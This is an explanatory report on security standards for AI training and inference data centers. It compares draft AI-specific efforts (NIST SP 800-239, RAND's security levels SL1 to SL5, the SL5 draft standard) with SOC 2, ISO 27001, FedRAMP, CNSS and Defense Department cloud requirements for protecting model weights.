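# Security standards for AI training and inference data centers, compared with conventional requirements

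## What an AI data center contains and what a security standard does

An AI data center is a site full of specialized computers that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. A security standard is a written set of requirements for protecting such a site and the information in it, such as who may log in, which networks may connect, and how many people must approve a risky command. Data centers have had security standards for decades, but they were written for business computing or government information. Since 2024, researchers and officials have been working on standards for AI sites, and most of that work is still in draft. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found no established standards or guidelines made specifically for AI data centers.

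Draft SP 800-239 is a threat and gap analysis that NIST intends as groundwork for later guidelines. It covers only the computing environment, while a parallel effort covers the building, power and cooling, supply chain, and staff. Public comment closed on September 25, 2026.

### Chips, weights and checkpoints

Most of the computing in an AI data center runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most familiar kind; others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Several accelerators sit in a host, an ordinary server with its own processor and operating system. The largest AI developers use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

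That many chips are useful only if they work as one computer, so the internal network matters as much as the chips do. Inside a rack, a link such as Nvidia's NVLink connects the accelerators. Between racks, InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet connects the hosts. These networks often use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through that machine's operating system. Because the chips work together, most of the traffic in a training cluster runs between machines inside the site. Engineers call this east-west traffic, and they call traffic that enters or leaves the site north-south traffic.

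Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, described them as massive matrices that mostly sit in data centers, though some companies still had copies on researchers' laptops. Accelerators increasingly hold each weight in 16 or 8 bits, so a model with a trillion weights fills one to two terabytes. RAND, a US policy research organization, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because whoever copies them can use the model with almost no restraint. Their size helps the defender somewhat because, as IAPS pointed out, nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights or pass it on in conversation, and moving it out of a building unnoticed is harder than moving a document.

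A long training run also leaves copies of the model behind. At this scale hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed host can stop a run that has been going for weeks. The job therefore frequently saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can restart. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that these copies are portable. Newer techniques speed recovery by replaying only the part of a calculation that a fault destroyed, but there is still reason to keep checkpoints, and a site that keeps them has several copies of the model to guard.

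### One training job and one user request

Guo and Tomlinson divide the site into four zones, a layout they took from high-performance computing, the supercomputers on which scientists run simulations. The computing zone contains the hosts, the accelerators and the networks between them. The data storage zone contains training data, checkpoints and finished models. People and data enter and leave through the access zone. Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, schedule jobs, keep logs and look for intruders.

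A training job starts in the access zone. Text, video and other raw files enter through a data transfer node, a machine that moves bulk data at high speed, and go into object storage, which is cheap and very large and has only two basic operations, PUT and GET. A researcher logs in, also through the access zone, and submits the job. Scheduling software in the management zone, often SLURM or Kubernetes, finds free hosts and starts the job.

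The hosts in the computing zone first turn the raw files into tokens, the small units of data that a model takes in. Each accelerator then reads a batch of tokens into its high-bandwidth memory, which shares a package with the chip, and calculates gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the model's error. The accelerators pool their gradients over the internal network, an operation called an all-reduce. The job adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch. It periodically writes a checkpoint to the storage zone.

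Administrators can also reach every host through its baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that runs independently of the host's operating system. It reports temperature and power draw, and can restart the host, change its startup settings and install firmware. These controllers connect to the management zone over a separate network. The controllers and this network make up the management plane. An intruder who takes over the management plane has the same access as the administrators, so the Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to give it their highest level of protection.

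A user's request takes a shorter path. It arrives at the AI gateway, a server in the access zone that tracks usage, limits the rate of requests, filters content and chooses a machine to answer. That machine, in the computing zone, already has the weights in memory. It produces the answer one token at a time, and for each token the accelerator often has to read the weights from memory again, along with cached results from earlier tokens. Some services also fetch documents during a request, from the storage zone or a customer's own database. The answer leaves through the access zone, and a record of the exchange usually goes into the logs.

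Running a trained model like this is called inference. Training reads data in large batches and writes frequent checkpoints, while inference makes many small reads for many users at once and places even greater demands on memory. For security, the larger difference is probably that researchers who train models keep bringing in new code and data, while a site that only runs a finished model can freeze its software. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) therefore proposes sites with fixed software and limited connectivity. A public chatbot can't limit its connections in this way, because strangers must be able to reach it all day. Both training and inference require the weights to be in the accelerators' memory, so storing them in an encrypted archive is not enough to protect them.

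### Controls, baselines and overlays

Security specialists distinguish three objectives. Confidentiality means that only authorized people and programs can read something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without authorization, and availability means that it works when people need it. *AI Integrity* (2026) bases its proposed standard for AI developers on the first two. Under confidentiality it includes weights, training data and algorithmic innovations. Under integrity it includes freedom from tampering and from secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in a model to serve a particular party. Leaving out availability seems defensible where theft is the main fear, since a company can restart a halted training run but cannot take back a stolen model. A cloud provider would want availability included because its customers pay for a service that works when they need it.

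A control is one requirement that serves these objectives, and SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalog of controls. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* uses part of the catalog to define three sets of controls, called baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. For each of the three objectives, an organization rates the harm that a loss would do to it, from limited to severe or catastrophic, and the highest rating determines the baseline. A store of weights whose theft would be catastrophic therefore starts from the high baseline, even if an outage would do only limited harm. The organization may then relax some controls that serve only availability if a risk assessment supports the change.

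NIST calls this adjustment tailoring. Besides relaxing controls, an organization can substitute one for another, add more from the catalog and fill in the blanks that many controls contain. It has to record its reasons for removing a control.

When many organizations run the same unusual kind of system, they can tailor a baseline once and share the result, which is called an overlay. An overlay can add, change or remove controls, and it can be stricter or looser than the baseline. NIST already has overlays for industrial control systems and for high-performance computing. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*, any community of interest can write one, so a private group doesn't have to wait for the government. The SL5 Task Force did so in March 2026 with version 0.1 of its draft SL5 standard, named after the highest level on a RAND scale of protection.

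A system with all its controls installed still needs permission to run, at least in government. Accreditation is an authority's formal decision that a site or system may operate at a given sensitivity. NIST calls its version authorization and describes it as a decision to accept risk. An official weighs whether the controls together give enough protection, and a system can pass with a failed control if the others make up for it.

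### Dual authorization as an example

Control AC-3(2) in SP 800-53 is a single sentence requiring dual authorization, the approval of two people, for actions that each organization lists itself. In the accompanying discussion, NIST explains that the control is meant to address insider threats. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people do not get the chance to collude, and cautions organizations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could endanger the public.

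None of NIST's three baselines includes the control. The operator of an ordinary high-impact system must restrict administrators' privileges and log their use, but one administrator with the right account can still act alone. The baselines omit the control because, as NIST states, they do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. Organizations that face either will probably need extra controls.

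The draft SL5 standard adds a requirement that two people approve operations on covered models, which are those a developer has designated as needing SL5 protection, and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a custodian from the top tier of the draft's staff vetting scheme. Software must enforce the rule, either through an approval process that blocks the command until both people agree or through a key divided so that neither person's share works alone.

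Suppose an engineer wants to copy a covered model's checkpoint to another storage system. Under NIST's high baseline, her account may permit the copy, and a log records it. Under the SL5 standard, a second person must approve the copy first if the company has included such copies on its list of actions that need a second person's approval. To steal the model this way, she would have to recruit or deceive a colleague.

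For dual authorization, the SL5 draft tells companies what to emphasize but leaves them to list the actions themselves. Some of its other controls are more specific. The one on device authentication, for example, specifies that the devices to be authenticated are the accelerators that handle covered models' weights. An assessor can check that requirement against the text, but for dual authorization she would first have to judge whether the company's list is adequate.

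### Standards, laws, certificates and company policies

A standard is not binding by itself. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a White House budget office circular require a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls for US federal systems, including those that contractors run for an agency. National security systems follow separate rules. SP 800-53 is voluntary for a private AI company that runs no federal systems, and SP 800-239 is also voluntary for companies. The SL5 standard is a private group's proposal. IAPS expects a finished AI standard to be useful to governments, which could write it into purchasing and export conditions, and to companies, which could use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are.

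A certificate makes such a showing more convincing. It records an outside assessor's finding that an organization met a standard at the time of the assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for third-party checks with deep access to non-public information, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework." Guo and Tomlinson observe that conventional audits are weak on timing, because they examine a site at a single moment and an AI site's models and data change constantly.

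In a company policy, the company sets its own commitments and can cite standards without adopting them in full. Microsoft's framework for its most capable models refers to SP 800-53, the commercial audit scheme SOC 2 and RAND's report on model weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework's containment measures at 49%. It credited the explicit references to standards but criticized the framework for offering possible examples instead of specifying what Microsoft would implement. In a separate report on the government's role, RAND noted that competitive pressure raises doubts about voluntary commitments, but that overly strict rules could hold back innovation and keep small firms out.

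### What the SL5 authors ask of an AI standard

The authors of the SL5 standard want standards for AI data centers to be specific to the use, built for productivity and updateable.

The first property is the easiest to justify, because a rule that concentrates on traffic at the edge of a network will miss most of what happens in a training cluster. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a separate research agenda, also recommends that standards start from the technical characteristics of the systems they protect, and warns that companies may otherwise comply without becoming secure. It recommends that standards cover the whole system, from hardware to attacks on the model itself, because an attacker can go around a defense that is strong in only one place. Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard is only a partial overlay and is not yet meant to cover the whole system.

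Productivity is a more unusual requirement for a security document. Thiergart gave the reasons for it in her 2025 talk: US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and compartmentalizing information as strictly as government programs do would slow research too much. She also said engineers would refuse to move to the desert to live beside the machines. These were her impressions from dealing with the companies, and she offered no measurements. Still, a company can decline to adopt a voluntary standard if it thinks the standard will make it lose to competitors.

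Security standards are hard to update. *AI Security Priorities* calls for regular review as AI capabilities and attacks change. NIST also revises its baselines, but each change goes through a public review that NIST designed partly for stability. The first version of the SL5 standard deals mainly with things that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware purchases, so that SL5 protection is possible by 2028 or 2029. The task force can revise the text at any time, but a company that has already begun construction and ordered its chips can follow the new version only as far as its original design allows.

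## What enterprise and government data centers are required to do

In the United States, no general law specifies which security controls a business data center must install, although sectors such as banking and health care have their own rules. Customers ask for evidence of security before they sign a contract, and auditors supply it. Government systems, and the commercial services that agencies use, must follow rules that get stricter as the information gets more sensitive. A company's own management decides how much protection is enough under the commercial schemes, whereas an official usually decides under the government ones.

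### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

SOC 2 is an audit scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company describes one of its systems, such as a cloud service, and the controls that protect it. An independent accounting firm tests those controls against a set of criteria. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and the company may add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. The criteria set goals, such as restricting access to protected information, and the company chooses how to meet them.

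A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, the auditor might check whether the company closed accounts on time for a sample of employees who left during that period. A clean Type II report is good evidence that the company did what it described, but much weaker evidence that a skilled attacker would fail, because the auditor mostly checks procedures and records. The company also chooses which system to submit. An AI company could have a clean report for its public service even if its research cluster, which holds the same weights, was not audited.

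ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2022, covers how a company manages information security. The company must identify its risks, decide how to treat each one, assign responsibility and review the results. An annex lists 93 controls, and the company has to justify both the ones it applies and the ones it leaves out. An accredited certification body audits the company's documents first, then its practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. Certification shows that the company has a working process for finding and treating risks in the part of the business it submitted for audit. Management decides which risks to accept, so a company that judged espionage unlikely could pass with few defenses against it.

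Neither scheme specifies which attackers a company must defend against. Each company assesses its own threats, which for most businesses are criminals, careless employees and, occasionally, dishonest ones. Companies are usually protecting customers' data. Both schemes rely heavily on the company's managers, who set the scope, and in practice on its administrators, whose accounts can reach almost everything. Because audits are about a year apart, both schemes also depend on change being fairly slow.

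### The Cybersecurity Framework and TIA-942

Version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), published in 2024, lists security outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organization records which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then works toward those it lacks. This process can reveal gaps, such as having no plan for the theft of model weights, but the framework does not specify how strong the defenses must be. NIST neither assesses organizations nor issues certificates, so a company's claim to follow the framework usually rests on its own judgment. A 2017 executive order directed federal agencies to use the framework, but it is voluntary for private companies.

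Facility standards deal with the building. The best known is TIA-942 from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), now in its third revision, TIA-942-C. TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* lists the standard's scope as power, cooling, telecommunications, fire protection, physical security, safety, monitoring and surveillance. Independent auditors can rate a design or a finished building from 1 to 4. At Rated-3, staff can shut down any part of the power or cooling system for maintenance while the computers keep running. At Rated-4, the site also keeps running through a single unexpected fault.

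This standard mainly addresses outages, such as those caused by a failed generator, a fire or a flood. Its physical security requirements get stricter as the rating rises, which helps keep intruders out of the building. But a higher rating mainly improves uptime, and an attacker on the network could copy weights out of a Rated-4 building as easily as out of a Rated-1 building. Buildings change slowly, so a rating stays informative longer than a software audit does.

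### NIST's baselines and the rules for contractors

Government requirements start from the low, moderate and high baselines of NIST SP 800-53. Before an official authorizes a federal system, assessors read documents, interview staff and test the system. For the baselines, NIST assumes a general-purpose, networked system with several users, some of whom are not allowed to see everything in it. It also assumes that information stays useful for days or weeks and that the organization has the resources to implement the controls. The baselines do not cover insiders, advanced persistent threats, classified information or links between networks of different security domains.

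Model weights fit the first assumption because a stolen model stays useful for months. A training cluster does not fit the assumption of a general-purpose system well. In such cases, NIST warns that some controls may not apply and expects the operator to tailor them. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 of the catalog in August 2025, which added controls on software updates and patches but did not change the baselines. An organization that follows only a baseline therefore does not have to adopt the new controls. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page last updated in July 2026, lists no later release.

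SP 800-171 sets security requirements for contractors, universities and other outside organizations that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is government information that is not secret but that a law or policy requires agencies to safeguard, such as some technical drawings. NIST derived the requirements from the moderate baseline, keeping mainly the controls that protect confidentiality. Revision 2 contains 110 requirements. NIST has since issued Revision 3, but Smithers' *Whatever Happened to NIST SP 800-171r3* explains that the Defense Department told its contractors in May 2024 to follow Revision 2 until further notice.

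A clause in defense contracts makes these requirements binding, and the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check that contractors comply. Level 2 of the program covers the 110 requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Pentagon Issues Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements for Defense Contractors* says contractors can meet Level 2 through a self-assessment or an assessment by a certified outside organization. In July 2026 the department suspended the program's second phase, according to Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*. The office of the department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) now allows contracts to require only self-assessments. A contractor at Level 2 repeats its self-assessment every three years and affirms its compliance annually. Passing therefore currently depends on the contractor's own assessment, though a false affirmation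 to the government carries legal risk. A task force is reviewing the program, and Secureframe, a compliance vendor, expected the task force's report in the autumn of 2026.

The pause also put aside the part of the program meant to protect against stronger attackers. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 3* (2025), written before the pause, describes a third level for information that needs protection against advanced persistent threats. A contractor at that level would also have to meet requirements from the supplement SP 800-172, and a government team would assess it. The department had planned to start using this level in November 2026. NIST is also revising the supplement, and *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance May Impact Government Contractors* reports that it extended the comment period on the draft to January 16, 2026.

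### FedRAMP after the 2026 reforms

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews commercial cloud services so that agencies can share the results. It adapts the SP 800-53 baselines to cloud services, and on the established route an accredited outside firm tests each service. Each agency then decides whether to accept the risk of using the service. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* traces the current program to a 2022 act of Congress and a 2024 White House budget office memorandum that replaced the earlier guidance.

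For years, the highest FedRAMP authorization level was High. The Consolidated Rules for 2026, which took effect on July 4, replaced the low, moderate and high levels with certification classes, and FedRAMP matches High to Class D. Unlike the old levels, a class shows how much evidence a provider has committed to supply, and FedRAMP warns agencies not to read it as a measure of how secure the service is. Even Class D does not cover systems that process classified information.

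FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* recommends Class A, the lowest class, to companies that already have a SOC 2 Type II report and a mature security program. FedRAMP considers Class A adequate for pilots, testing and uses with very little risk, such as processing public information.

Providers can get certified through Rev5, the older route, which works through the SP 800-53 controls, or through 20x, the newer one, which relies more on automated evidence. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the program will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, and will keep existing ones active until at least the end of 2028. The 20x route to Class D is still a pilot, which FedRAMP scheduled for October 2026 to March 2027. Most providers seeking Class D currently need to use Rev5 and have a sponsoring agency. FedRAMP also recommends Rev5 for services that run their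 own data centers, as many AI companies do or plan to do.

The reforms changed Rev5 as well. FedRAMP used to fill in many of the blanks in SP 800-53 controls, such as how often a provider must do something. It has removed most of those values and expects providers to choose their own and compete on quality. This gives good engineers more freedom but makes the old FedRAMP High baseline a less uniform standard, because two providers can now meet the same control with different values. Reporting has become more demanding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) lists quarterly reports, formal notice of significant changes and, for some incidents, a deadline as short as 15 minutes. Most of the new rules become mandatory for existing Rev5 services on January 1, 2027.

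FedRAMP assumes that a service changes constantly and that agencies need to be told about the changes. Its assumptions about attackers still come largely from NIST's baselines. It is meant to protect the agencies' data, and it covers the provider's own models only as part of the service.

### National security systems

A national security system is a government system that handles classified information, intelligence work, military command or similar functions, whether an agency or a contractor runs it. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets the rules for these systems. Its Instruction 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), applies to all of them. It adds controls to NIST's baselines and takes precedence over NIST's documents where the two differ.

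CNSS makes these additions because it views attackers differently. It assumes that insider threats exist in the organizations that run these systems, and that advanced persistent threats are targeting the systems and "may already exist" inside them. CNSS cautions that the baselines address these threats only minimally. The baselines do not address classified information, which needs a separate overlay.

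NIST sets a system's baseline by the highest of its ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, while CNSS keeps the three ratings separate. Under CNSS, a system can be rated high for confidentiality and integrity but moderate for availability, and its operator selects controls to match. CNSS is also stricter about exceptions. An operator may drop a control if the risk it addresses is absent, but not for lack of money or ability to install it. In that case, the operator must document the shortfall for the official who decides whether to accept the risk.

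### Impact Levels 5 and 6

The Defense Department adds its own requirements to these when it buys cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes them, and its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts information into four Impact Levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 5 is for controlled information that needs extra protection and for unclassified national security systems. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret, and the guide doesn't cover anything above that. Levels 5 and 6 both require high confidentiality and integrity, while the customer's contract specifies the required availability.

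DISA's guide, in its release of January 2025, builds Impact Level 6 from several documents. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online tool for selecting SL5 controls, puts the main layers in this order:

1. The FedRAMP High baseline is the foundation.
2. CNSSI 1253 adds the controls for national security systems, selected for high confidentiality and high integrity.
3. The Classified Information Overlay adds what is needed for handling classified data.
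4. FedRAMP+ adds the Defense Department's own controls and changes some of the values in the earlier layers.

Where two layers conflict, the later one applies. If FedRAMP High allowed a provider thirty days for some task and FedRAMP+ allowed fifteen, the provider would have fifteen. DISA can require further overlays for particular kinds of data, such as personal information. FedRAMP has removed its own values, but this probably weakens the stack less than it weakens FedRAMP High alone, because CNSS sets its own values for national security systems. The stack matters for AI because the catalog builds SL5 from Impact Level 6, changing some selections and adding new controls.

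Level 5 uses the same foundation without the Classified Information Overlay, and it adds CNSS's plus-sign controls when the system is a national security system. The larger practical difference is that Level 6 requires all of the provider's infrastructure for the service to be separate from its other infrastructure. Level 6 users reach the service through the department's Secret network or another approved circuit. A DISA rule reproduced by ATO Pathways requires the equipment to be in a facility approved for classified processing. Rooms for the most sensitive intelligence must also meet the ICD 705 construction rules, and TEMPEST rules limit electromagnetic leakage.

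A provider needs a sponsor within the department to get a Level 6 service approved. An accredited outside firm assesses the service, and DISA decides whether to grant a provisional authorization. If the site belongs to a contractor, DISA reviews the assessment jointly with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The military organization that wants to use the service then decides whether to allow its own data on it. DISA can revoke its authorization if the provider stops complying, and changes to the service can require a new review.

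DISA authorizes individual cloud services rather than data centers, even when one building houses several providers' equipment. For unclassified services, the assessor examines the building's physical controls as part of each service's assessment. An operator therefore cannot have a site approved at Level 5 and assume that the approval covers every cluster inside it.

DISA has since updated the guide. *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), by the cloud vendor Knox Systems, lists the current release as V1R6, from December 2025. It describes the same four levels and the same practice of adding the department's controls to FedRAMP's.

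### A company with unclassified weights worth billions

A US company can spend billions of dollars training a model without being legally bound by any of the regimes above, provided the weights are unclassified and stored in its own cluster and the company has no government contracts. The EU's AI Act separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, but it does not impose any of these control sets. The company's strongest obligations probably come from business customers, whose contracts can require a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate.

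A company's model weights do not become controlled unclassified information just by being valuable or dangerous. DISA's definition excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems and that did not come from the government or someone acting for it. If the company signed a defense contract and received controlled documents, SP 800-171 would apply to the systems that held them. A model trained on those documents might be a harder case, since models can reproduce parts of their training data.

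Selling the model to the government brings only some copies of it under government security requirements. If an agency wants to use the model as a cloud service, the company will normally need a FedRAMP certification for that service. According to FedRAMP, a commercial cloud service is usually not a federal information system, so the rules for federal systems do not apply to it directly. If the military wants to use the model with Secret information, the copy that serves it needs an Impact Level 6 environment. None of these rules cover an identical copy in the company's research cluster, so a thief would target that copy, and the company would lose just as much.

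The company can adopt some of the regimes voluntarily. It can commission a SOC 2 audit, seek ISO 27001 certification, have its building rated under TIA-942 and organize its work around the CSF. It can also apply SP 800-53 or SP 800-171 to its weights and hire someone to check the result. The rest are harder to adopt in full because they depend on a relationship with the government. DISA's definition of a cloud service requires a provider and a customer, so a cluster a company runs for its own research does not qualify. Only a provider under contract to a federal department can offer a Level 6 service. The company could copy the controls Level 6 requires, but no government official would assess or authorize the result.

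The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from a proven set of controls, such as NIST's high baseline, and documenting where it does not fit the accelerator network and the management plane. That is sensible because many assessors already know the baseline, but CNSSI 1253 looks like a better match for this company. It assumes insiders and persistent attackers, and it rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, so the company could give the highest priority to preventing theft and tampering without also paying for the highest availability. A private company would still lack many of the protections around a government system, such as security clearances and help from counterintelligence agencies. CNSS also considers its baselines a minimum against both kinds of attacker, so the company would need to add a good deal to them.

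The table gives the position as of December 2026.

| Regime | Asset | Assumed attacker | Assessor | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A system the company selects, usually with customer data | The company decides | Independent accounting firm | Voluntary; customers often require it by contract |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Information within a scope the company sets | The company decides | Accredited certification body | Voluntary; customers often require it by contract |
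| CSF 2.0 | The organization's systems and data | The organization decides | None required | Voluntary for companies; federal agencies must use it |
| TIA-942-C | The building, its power and its cooling | Mainly faults, fire and weather; some physical intruders | Independent auditor, if the owner wants a rating | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
| SP 800-53 baselines | Federal information and systems | General threats; insiders and persistent attackers left out | Agency or independent assessor; an official authorizes | Binding on federal systems; voluntary for others |
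| SP 800-171 Revision 2 | Controlled unclassified information outside government | General threats; SP 800-172 adds persistent attackers | The contractor itself while CMMC is paused | Binding through defense contracts |
| FedRAMP Class D (formerly High) | Unclassified agency data in a cloud service | Largely as in the SP 800-53 high baseline | Accredited outside firm; each agency authorizes its own use | Needed for cloud services in sensitive agency systems |
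| CNSSI 1253 | National security systems | Includes insiders and persistent attackers, to a minimal degree | Government assessors; an official authorizes | Binding on all national security systems |
| Impact Level 5 | Sensitive unclassified defense data and unclassified national security systems | As in CNSSI 1253 for national security systems | Accredited outside firm, then DISA | Binding on cloud services that hold such data |
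| Impact Level 6 | Information classified up to Secret | As in CNSSI 1253, with added protection for classified data | Accredited outside firm, then DISA, with the counterintelligence agency for contractors' sites | Binding on cloud services that hold such data; open only to federal contractors |

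## Security levels and the attackers they are meant to stop

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 leave each company to decide which attackers it faces, whereas *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) bases its security levels on an analysis of attackers. It lists the ways someone might steal the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, then judges who could use each one and what would stop them. From this it derives five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which the SL5 Task Force and others have since adopted.

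### How RAND matched attacks to attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff members at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar to any security team, such as cracking passwords or exploiting outdated software. The list also includes bribery, getting a spy hired, picking up signals that leak from equipment, an armed break-in and a military takeover. Five vectors are specific to AI, including distillation, in which an attacker trains another model to imitate the original using its answers, without access to its weights.

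RAND included an attack vector if it had worked in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The public cases are often ordinary. For example, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the vendor had released a fix.

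RAND sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which combine money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access in one scale. Attackers in each grade can do everything that those in lower grades can. The scale is easy to use, but it groups very different attackers together. OC3, for example, includes crime syndicates as well as disgruntled employees, who may have little money but already have a login. RAND grouped them because robust defenses against either require similar investment, and SL3 includes the measures against both.

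Experts scored each vector for each grade from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). A score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation by the most capable attacker in the grade would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 security. If the attack consisted of beating a particular defense, the experts assumed that the company had that defense. An attack succeeded if it brought the attacker closer to stealing the weights, even if it didn't obtain them. RAND showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. The final scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors.

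The scores helped RAND assign security measures to levels. Suppose a way of eavesdropping on cables scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4. Measures against it would go into SL4, the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. RAND then adjusted the levels with the experts, partly to add backups in case a defense failed. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepared only for criminals and insiders could leave those routes open to a state.

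The scores are most reliable for weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, where the experts mostly agreed. They disagreed much more about states, physical intrusion, supply chains and spying, which matter most for SL4 and SL5. RAND warned that its assessments might underestimate the threat. Advanced state operations rarely become public, and a state that has already built its tools can reuse them with few additional resources. AI has also changed what attackers can do since the scores were produced in 2024. Nevo, the study's lead author, has since warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. Some attackers who belonged in OC2 in 2024 can probably now do things that RAND expected only from OC3.

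### The five levels

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also needs everything in SL1 and SL2. From SL3 upward, RAND requires several independent layers of security, because it assumes that attackers will get past some of them.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Multifactor login, regular updates, basic staff training | Not specified |
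| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Interfaces that make copying weights difficult, an insider threat program | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing | 4 |
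| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers | 8 |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company at SL2 may therefore have good defenses against outsiders while one employee with the right access can still copy a model.

The top two grades both include the most capable states. OC4 covers their standard operations, which they can run more than 100 times a year, and OC5 covers the handful they give the highest priority. To choose a security level, a company therefore has to estimate how much hostile countries want its model, as well as identify those countries. They will probably want the model more as its abilities grow.

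RAND defined the top level more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 benchmark exempted models in production use from full isolation because customers need to reach them online. RAND's 2026 design for SL5 sites avoids part of this difficulty because the sites run only finished models.

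RAND offered its lists of measures as benchmarks and cautioned that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The lists also cite outside requirements that have since changed. SL3 calls for SP 800-171 and eventually CMMC Level 3, which is now on hold. SL4 calls for compliance with FedRAMP High, which is now Class D. A company that claims SL3 or SL4 today would need to explain which version of these requirements it met.

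### RAND's SL3 standard

RAND has since worked on a standard for SL3. RAND's Jair Aguirre was scheduled to give a talk titled "RAND SL3 Standard" at a NIST workshop on July 22, 2026, in the same session as Thiergart's talk on the SL5 standard (NIST, 2026). The workshop was part of NIST's work on standards for AI data centers. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* connects that work to the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for new technical standards for high-security sites.

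The 2024 benchmark is probably the best public guide to what SL3 involves. A company keeps weights on dedicated machines and reduces the number of people who can reach them. Those people work through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also hires an elite outside team to attack its system, gives the team access to the design and code, and has it test what an insider could do. Unlike the SL5 draft, SL3 does not require the company to cut its whole research network off from the outside. Some experts wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser, but they had no deep disagreement about it. They did argue about how many people should have access to weights, with some saying that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens and others considering this unnecessary or unworkable.

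An SL3 standard would be useful soon because leading companies may already be close to that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, rated their security as broadly equivalent to SL3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more uneven industry, in which some developers have committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

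The newsletter article also describes a lapse that suggests its rating may be too high. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 requires a company's supply chain to be as secure as the company itself. A standard with checkable requirements would help outsiders judge whether a company has reached SL3.

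### The SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for a more extreme case, an AI company that is close to fully automating its own research. They expect such a company's models to be worth more for internal research than for serving customers. The network in the draft therefore supports development, training and internal use. A company that still earns most of its money from a public chatbot would have to run the chatbot elsewhere.

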